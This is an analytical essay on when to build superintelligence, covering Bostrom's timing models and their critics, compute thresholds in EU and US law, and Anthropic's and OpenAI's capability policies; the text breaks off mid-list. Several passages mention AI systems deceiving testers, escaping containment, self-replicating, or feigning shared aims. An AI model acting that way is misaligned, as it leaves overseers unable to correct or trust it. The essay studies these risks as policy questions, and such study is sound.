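In Jones's one-time gamble, people adopt AI either immediately or never. In reality, they could also wait until AI is safer, though some would die in the meantime. In a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long they should wait. He concludes that long delays are seldom worthwhile, which shocked some readers because he has spent much of his career warning about existential risk.

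Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics of AI often do. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but will certainly die before long without the operation. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon might improve the patient's chances, but the patient could die during the wait. Delaying superintelligence carries a similar risk, because about 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases and ageing that superintelligence might cure.

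The paper takes a person-affecting stance, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it would kill about eight billion people, and the loss of all later generations does not make it worse. Bostrom leaves for later work an analysis from the impersonal stance, which also counts everyone who might live in the future.

### The 97 per cent figure

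The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

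(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97.1 per cent.

When a reader objected to this figure, Bostrom replied that he did not mean a 97 per cent risk was acceptable. The calculation shows only that, under its assumptions, launching would lengthen the average life at any risk up to that level. It leaves out much that matters. For example, it counts a 1,400-year life as exactly 35 times as valuable as a 40-year one, although few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

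The figure also depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent. Jones similarly found that people should accept much more risk for longer lives than for greater wealth.

### How long to wait

Waiting to launch superintelligence is worthwhile only if it makes the launch safer. Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, and that one person in 40 dies each year until the launch. Suppose launching today would carry a 50 per cent risk and the fraction removed is a tenth. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, while each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, so waiting is worthwhile. Each later year of research removes less risk, but the death rate stays the same.

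Let p be the remaining risk, r the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. A little more waiting lowers the chance of dying in the launch at the rate pr. It also raises the chance of missing a launch that would have succeeded, at the rate m₀(1 − p), less the small chance m₁ of dying in that time anyway. The two sides balance when

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

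In the example, r is about 0.105, so people should launch when the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent, which takes 9.4 years. The starting risk changes how long people should wait but not the 18.6 per cent threshold. People who start at 20 per cent should wait eight months, and people who start at 5 per cent should launch immediately.

An early launch is best when safety research is either very fast or very slow. If the risk started at 50 per cent and research halved it every year, the best wait would be only 3.9 years, because the work would soon be done. If research removed just 1 per cent of the risk each year, it would be best not to wait at all, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety.

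Bostrom then adds three complications. Discounting the future by 3 per cent a year lengthens the wait, because it greatly reduces the value of the extra centuries while leaving the next few years almost untouched. If life after a successful launch is twice as good, the wait is shorter. Giving extra years less value the more of them a person already has makes people more careful with the years they can count on, so the wait lengthens again. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these waits when research removes a tenth of the risk each year, and the last column follows from them:

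| Assumption added (each row keeps those above it) | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

These results would not change much if life after the launch were a thousand times better rather than twice as good. Once the benefit is large enough, people mainly want to live to receive it, so they compare the risk of dying before the launch with the risk of dying from it.

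The death rate makes a bigger difference, and the model's rate is too high for short delays. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.76 per cent of the world's population dies each year, less than a third of the 2.5 per cent that Bostrom assumes. He gets his figure by spreading the deaths evenly over time, but most people with 40 years left will not die in the next ten. With a rate of 1 per cent, which allows for some ageing, his formula lengthens the wait in the first row from 9.4 years to about 17 and lowers the risk at launch from 19 to 8 per cent.

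Any single launch date suits some people better than others. A healthy 20-year-old can easily wait a decade, but someone dying of cancer cannot. People whose lives are miserable also have less to lose from a risky early launch. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to helping the worst off, should therefore want an earlier launch than the averages suggest. Bostrom rejects the opposing view that about 70 years make a full life and further years add little, which would mean that the old gain little from an early launch while the young risk losing most of a normal life. He argues that people's reasons for not wanting to be very old, such as pain and loneliness, might no longer apply after superintelligence. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

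### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates building a system capable of superintelligence from deploying it at scale. Until the system exists, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Afterwards they can test the system itself, and even use it to help with the research. He therefore expects a burst of progress on safety, followed by a slowdown once researchers have solved the easier problems.

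In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, 25 per cent for the next year and 5 per cent for the five years after that. If the system exists today and the starting risk is 20 or 50 per cent, the best pause before deployment is 1.3 years, when the 25 per cent rate ends. If the starting risk is 80 per cent, the best pause is 6.3 years.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards the capability, then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment. He places precaution at the point when a system capable of superintelligence already exists, much later than most defenders of the threshold argument would.

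In Bostrom's model, building the system faster can make its launch riskier. Suppose the system would normally take five years to build, the starting risk is 50 per cent, and safety research removes 5 per cent of that risk each year during building. The best plan in the model, if it were possible, would be to skip all five years and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch would then carry a risk of about 26 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if people had taken the five years before pausing. They would accept the extra risk of extinction to get the cures sooner.

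The pause also depends on rapid safety progress that nobody has yet seen. Researchers could plausibly learn a lot from the real system, but they would have to keep it contained while they studied it. If it could deceive its testers or escape, the danger would begin before the pause did.

Basing the length of the pause on test results is more useful than fixing it in advance. Bostrom models a series of tests in which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk, so the tests can identify a terrible system but can hardly be used to distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 years to about 5 and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk, because people launch early when a system keeps passing. Testing improves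 the expected result in both cases, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

It is unclear who would carry out such a pause. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company pausing until a rival catches up, since that pause would end automatically. But he puts current leads at a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would probably need a government or an international agreement.

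He warns that pauses of that kind can do more harm than good:

- If the pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more.
- Work may move to less careful countries, or to military projects that the rules exempt.
- Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances in a sudden leap when the pause ends.
- Enforcement may require a powerful control apparatus that outlasts its purpose.
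- A temporary pause may become permanent, as a swimmer who dreads cold water can keep putting off getting in.

Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### What the model leaves out

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to the paper's exclusive focus on people alive today. It infuriates him that Bostrom can always reply that he has merely worked out what one stance implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis and postpone one that looks beyond people alive today. He says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares.

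Commenters on a forum where Bostrom posted the paper made similar complaints. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and finds it useful to examine one part at a time, as he did with the impersonal stance in earlier papers. He added that governments act much more as if only their current citizens mattered than as if all possible future people did.

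One critic replied that people can care less about future generations than about themselves without being indifferent to human extinction. This is a good reply, and it makes a large difference to the result of Bostrom's own formula. If only humanity's survival counted, the only drawback of waiting would be the chance that some other catastrophe ended civilisation first. If that chance were 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait in the main example would rise from 9.4 years to about 38, and the risk at launch would be just under 1 per cent.

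A smaller concern for the future also makes a large difference. Another commenter proposed assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the main example, that is about 91 years each, because life expectancy in the model is so long. This sacrifice would extend the wait to nearly 20 years and lower the risk at launch from 19 to about 6 per cent.

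Other commenters called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, but the exact number matters less than they thought, as long as it is large. Even unlimited lifespans would shorten the wait in the main example only to 9.1 years. If a successful launch gave people just 20 more years, however, the same formula would make the best wait about 20 years.

Medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, so fewer people would die during a pause. Bostrom considers the extreme case in which death rates fall to their post-launch level as soon as the capability arrives. In the scenario with the 1.3-year pause and a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best pause then becomes 6.3 years, or nearly 15 if people discount the future by 1.5 per cent a year instead of 3. One commenter complained that the paper never estimates how likely such medical progress is. This is a serious gap, because the surgery comparison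 only works if there is no other treatment.

People also care about more than how long and how well they live. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom argues that love for relatives roughly cancels out, because the old want to delay for their grandchildren's sake and the young want a cure soon for their grandparents. But this argument considers only people who are alive now, so it leaves out the wish for humanity to continue.

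Häggström would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. The surgery comparison supports this requirement, because surgeons need their patients' permission and building superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once. A dying patient could reply that she never consented to the delay either. Still, people usually need permission to expose others to a risk of death, but not to refrain from building something that might save them.

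One commenter cited a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple calculation would then approve of killing nearly 97 per cent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. This might even be better than a 97 per cent risk of extinction, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom answered that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the numbers are the same, and that egalitarians would object to such unequal outcomes. These are good reasons to reject the killing, but they do not make the gamble acceptable.

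### Barnett's case against delay

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work with AI, reaches a similar conclusion without excluding future people from consideration at the start. He criticises Bostrom's 2003 argument that extinction would prevent so many future lives, perhaps more than 10<sup>23</sup>, that reducing its probability even slightly would be worth more than saving billions of people through faster progress.

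Barnett thinks this argument works for an asteroid, which might leave nobody to build a civilisation. But AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, and could settle the galaxy. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but the future would not be empty. He also thinks nobody can predict what a delay would do over billions of years, so people should judge it by its effects over the next few decades, as they judge housing policy.

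This leaves a trade-off between deaths from delay and deaths from AI. Barnett would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. The arithmetic supports him if only present lives count. A 10-point cut would save about 800 million lives on average, far more than the roughly 62 million people who die in a year. A one-point cut would save about 80 million, far fewer than the roughly 620 million who die in a decade. Even if AI could have prevented every death during a one-year delay, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

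Barnett doubts that delay would achieve this. Planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. He expects the same of AI and thinks the good behaviour of current models supports this.

The weakest part of Barnett's argument is the claim about replacement. It supports his case only if a civilisation of AI systems would be about as valuable as a human one, and nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious. Even someone who thought they would be could still want human beings to have a future. Extinction is also one of the few events whose long-run effects are easy to predict, because it is permanent. Planes and lifts are useful precedents only if people can still correct mistakes with advanced AI. Barnett's case therefore relies heavily on his belief that the risk of extinction is very low, and the behaviour of systems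 that people can still correct is limited evidence for that.

### Whether time brings knowledge or danger

Two economic models also reach different conclusions about speed. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2023) models a technology that raises productivity but might cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the industries that adopted the technology cannot switch back. People don't know at first how dangerous it is, but each year without a disaster makes them more confident that it is safe.

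Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as people learn. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly, since other people bear part of the damage.

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner find that faster growth can make humanity safer. They build on a 2020 paper in which Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", when people can already build technologies that could destroy them but are still too poor to pay for much protection. If this period lasts 20 years, with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 18 per cent. Getting through it in ten years would reduce the total to just under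 10 per cent, as long as moving faster did not raise the yearly risk. People would also become rich sooner and, for the same reason as in Jones's model, would be willing to give up more consumption for safety.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that time lets people learn more before they commit to something they can't undo, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that every year in the dangerous period adds to the risk and that further progress ends the period. If the risk came from each new step instead, 20 steps with a 1 per cent risk each would carry a total risk of 18 per cent however quickly they were taken, and hurrying would leave less time to make each step safe.

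Engineered diseases fit Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumption fairly well, because people are exposed to them every year until better defences arrive. Losing control of a superintelligence would be closer to a single irreversible step. Hurrying towards superintelligence might shorten people's exposure to the diseases, but would also leave them less time to learn how to control it.

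## Training compute as the legal line

Bostrom would have people pause once a system capable of superintelligence exists. That trigger would be hard to write into law, because people would disagree about which systems qualified, and the law would apply only after someone had built one. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have instead used training compute, with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU and 10<sup>26</sup> in the three states.

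### An estimate before the model exists

Anyone who knows how large a model will be and how much text it will learn from can estimate its training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, on which it trains. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly four times the European line but well short of the American one.

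Developers choose both numbers before training starts because they have to reserve the chips. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the preamble to the EU's AI Act expects developers to know, before the model is finished, that they will cross the line. Developers can't test what a model can do until it has been at least partly trained.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice, so 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 29,000 of them 100 days. At $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140 million, and the chip supplier, the data centre's owner and the electricity company would have records of it. The expense also keeps universities and most small firms below the line.

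The 10<sup>26</sup> figure entered American policy in October 2023, when an executive order by President Biden required developers to tell the government about models above it. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because even a fairly small one might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The state laws adopted the higher figure and have no separate threshold for biology.

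### What crossing the line requires

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a classification that depends mainly on whether a model has "high impact capabilities". Under *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has them if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model (partly by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

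Providers may contest the European presumption of systemic risk by showing that their model's capabilities don't pose such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the compute line as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

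California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires all these developers to publish basic facts about a new model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

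Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what they do if it does. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Every three months, they must normally also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

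The revenue test exempts companies that would struggle with the paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up that had raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing could train a model as powerful as any of OpenAI's without publishing a framework.

New York and Illinois have copied California's compute line and revenue test, and their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with New York by that date, through a portal that opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Only Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's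 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law but does not certify that its models are safe.

| Law | Compute line | Applies from | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | August 2025 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
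| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10<sup>26</sup> | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

None of these laws requires a company to stop at the line. New York and Illinois come closest in their wording. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, has almost the same rule. But New York's statement only has to give details such as the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company doesn't have to show that anything is safe. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but passing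 10<sup>25</sup> operations is not enough to justify that.

The American laws could still lead to a halt indirectly, because they let a state fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, including any promise to stop training at some level of danger. However, the developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. A fine of $1 million would also be less than 1 per cent of the cost of the training run.

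So the legislators are closer to Sunstein's suggestion that limited evidence of harm can justify a duty to test and report before it justifies a ban. They have not made the change of default that defenders of the threshold argument want. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state's House, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel. According to the Daily Herald, he said governments had responded to each of those with safeguards, rather than banning them or leaving them alone.

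Congress may adopt the same threshold. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would also cover developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original bill would have barred states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties, but that one of its sponsors now proposes to let stricter state laws stand. At the start of December 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

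### The bill that went further

California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, a bill much closer to the threshold argument. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

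In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people would use a model, so a large model that summarised emails would face the same strict standards as one that helped run a power grid.

Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous, but that is a reason to cover some of them too, not to exempt large ones. His complaint about use is reasonable for ordinary harms, such as a bad medical decision. It is weaker for the harms that worry defenders of the threshold argument, because a model able to escape its developer's control might do so whatever its customers used it for.

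After the veto, Newsom set up a working group to draft a policy for frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but does not ban releasing unreasonably risky models.

Much the same happened in New York. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and complained that its duties were broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law follows California's and omits the ban, so both governors accepted a line based on size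 once it triggered fewer legal duties.

### The same ability for less compute

Another problem with a fixed line is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models was falling about threefold a year. At that rate, developers could match a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations with only 10<sup>25</sup> after about 2.1 years. The $140 million training run would then cost about $14 million, even if chips became no cheaper, and the new model would be exempt from all three state laws despite being just as capable.

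An early example is V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1. A European official who looked only at compute would have examined Llama but not V3, even though V3 beat Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

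A leading company's newest model can also take less compute to train than its predecessor. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, a less capable model released six months earlier. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch expected later models to use more compute again, so this may have been a brief exception.

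The state definitions also do not count the operations a model uses after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it is given more time, and therefore more operations, to work on each one.

The number of models above the line is growing. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, but the number is projected to reach about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. By then, many of them will probably be unremarkable. If nobody moves the line, officials will receive more and more reports about ordinary models, while a growing number of capable models fall below it.

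The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued more broadly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are likely to fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Even when compute predicts a model's general ability fairly well, the danger also depends on what the model is good at, who can use it and how well its safeguards work.

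### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend using compute as a first filter, the only role Koessler gave it in her work on risk thresholds. They add that outsiders can check a developer's compute figure, and that tests and risk assessments of the selected models should decide what precautions a company must take.

This is how doctors use a cheap screening test. A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a better test, but a missed case can be very serious. On this view, it hardly matters if the developer of a harmless model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations has to file some reports, and the more serious worry is that a dangerous model could fall below the line.

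Heim and Koessler's approach deals with that worry fairly well as long as the largest models usually become dangerous first. Testing them would then give officials a year or two of warning about what cheaper models will soon be able to do. But the warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. Specialised models, such as those for biology, may also become dangerous before any larger model does.

The European law can cover some of these cases because the Commission may designate a model below the compute threshold. The American states' compute definitions give them no such power. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

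California and the EU also expect to revise their thresholds. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition so that it still covers models at the frontier. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. To cover only the most advanced models, it should rise as companies train with more compute. To catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a pathogen, it should fall roughly tenfold every two years as algorithms improve, so a single threshold can't do both. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) suggests that the set of models with systemic risk may also change as society adapts to more advanced models. That could justify a higher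 threshold if, for example, better defences had made the pathogen much less dangerous, but someone would have to check that they had.

Neither way of moving the line ties it to the point at which people become less able to correct an AI system's mistakes. Nobody has shown that this happens at 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and legislators chose those numbers largely because training compute is easy to measure and few companies use that much. Hundreds of models could exceed the line without causing harm, and a developer could still lose control of a model trained with less compute.

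## Capability levels at Anthropic and OpenAI, and what happened when they were reached

Anthropic and OpenAI set capability levels in 2023, before any of these laws passed, and promised to strengthen their safeguards or stop once a model's test results reached one. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its general promise to stop. Six months later, OpenAI could no longer say that its newest model was below the highest of its levels.

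### A promise that costs little if the danger never appears

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has ability X, they will delay release or further development until safeguard Y is in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, the trigger is a model that can advise an attacker well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The attacker has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

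A developer whose model reached that point would need two safeguards. The model would have to reliably withhold such advice, even from determined users. The developer would also have to make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes it refuse. A developer that could not provide both safeguards should not release the model or even store it. In practice, that probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

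Karnofsky thinks people who disagree about the danger from AI can still agree to adopt safeguards if it appears. Those who expect the danger soon will expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it is remote or imaginary will expect to pay for little more than some tests. Dean Ball would support a ban if he thought AI could master nanoengineering overnight, and he could sign a commitment saying so without changing his forecast.

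The agreement is less complete than it looks, because people still have to decide where to set the threshold. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, considers what people might have promised in 2020, such as to pause if AI systems behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. It points out that AI systems have since done these things or come close, and concludes that companies should pause now. This is too quick, because someone writing in 2020 could easily have set the threshold in the wrong place. A model that deceives a researcher in an experiment may still be far from able to do serious harm. But the post is right that a commitment is worthless if people move the threshold whenever a model gets near it.

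It is also difficult to test whether a model could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. The ideal experiment would ask novices to make a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody could do that safely. Researchers can substitute a harmless organism, or have a human expert play the AI over text chat to find out where novices most need help. Most often, they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons, but a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work.

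*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists promises to halt development among the features that company policies share. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back for long in a race towards large profits. He suggested that early versions of these promises could include an escape clause, which would release a company if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model.

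### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its AI Safety Levels were modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms. The third level, ASL-3, required strong measures against misuse and enough security that criminals or terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model's weights. Anthropic promised to pause training or release whenever it lacked the safeguards a model needed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI policy research institute, counts 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks.

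Anthropic kept the pledge to pause in the first few revisions of its policy but weakened some of the details. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running should lead to more testing, but no longer automatically to stronger safeguards. It also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders.

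On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said on the web page where it records changes to the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its capability level for automating AI research. It also said that ruling out that level with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic cannot commit to following the industry list unilaterally. Its earlier policy had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that the world's safety depends on the total risk from all developers. It says that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the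 careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Charles Jones described the same problem as a prisoner's dilemma.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

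| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is about to | Yes, until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
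| Anything else | No |

This differs from Karnofsky's escape clause when nobody knows how close the competitors are. The escape clause holds a company to its promise to pause unless it can point to a less careful rival that is about to overtake it, whereas version 3.0 requires Anthropic to pause only if it has clear evidence that no rival is near. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so this change in the burden of proof could matter a great deal.

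The conditions will also rarely hold. Bostrom put the leads of AI companies at a few months, which is hardly long enough for anyone to be sure that no competitor will catch up soon. The other promise applies only if every competitor is careful. A dangerous model is more likely to appear during a close race with at least one careless company, and in that case Anthropic has not promised to delay. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, but it could have done that without a policy.

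Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expected it to upset people who had thought the company was binding itself in advance to its commitments. He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The newsletter Transformer headlined its account "The end of voluntary pauses". GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice. It added that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react.

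GovAI is right about honesty, because governments that rely on a pledge the company will break under pressure may put off making laws of their own. But if-then commitments attracted both sides because optimists could build freely below the threshold and worriers were promised a stop above it. Since version 3.0, optimists can still build freely below the threshold, but the stop depends on what competitors do. Anthropic also gave up the promise before the situation it feared had arisen, so nobody found out whether a company that paused would have shamed others into pausing too.

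The levels still have some effect. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. For such models, the company promises to keep ASL-3 protections or better, including automated filters that are hard to trick. It expects to meet the standard it recommends to the industry.

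The higher level covers models that could help expert-backed teams with moderate resources make weapons far more damaging than Covid-19. Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to argue that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to trick such a model reliably or cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Anthropic itself promises less than this. It plans to extend ASL-3 protections to more topics and advise policymakers on detecting such attacks early.

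In May 2026, Anthropic revised the definition of this higher level in version 3.3 to better match the danger it had in mind. Version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months, took effect on 8 July. A company that redefines a level may be correcting a mistake or avoiding a limit on itself, and outsiders can rarely tell which. Anthropic does at least publish every version and list the changes.

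### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The version that applied in 2026 has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, because the model could do harm from inside the company.

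OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could kill or severely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. This condition brings the framework closer than the compute laws to the threshold argument, which concerns mistakes that nobody can correct.

For hacking, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

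- without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them;
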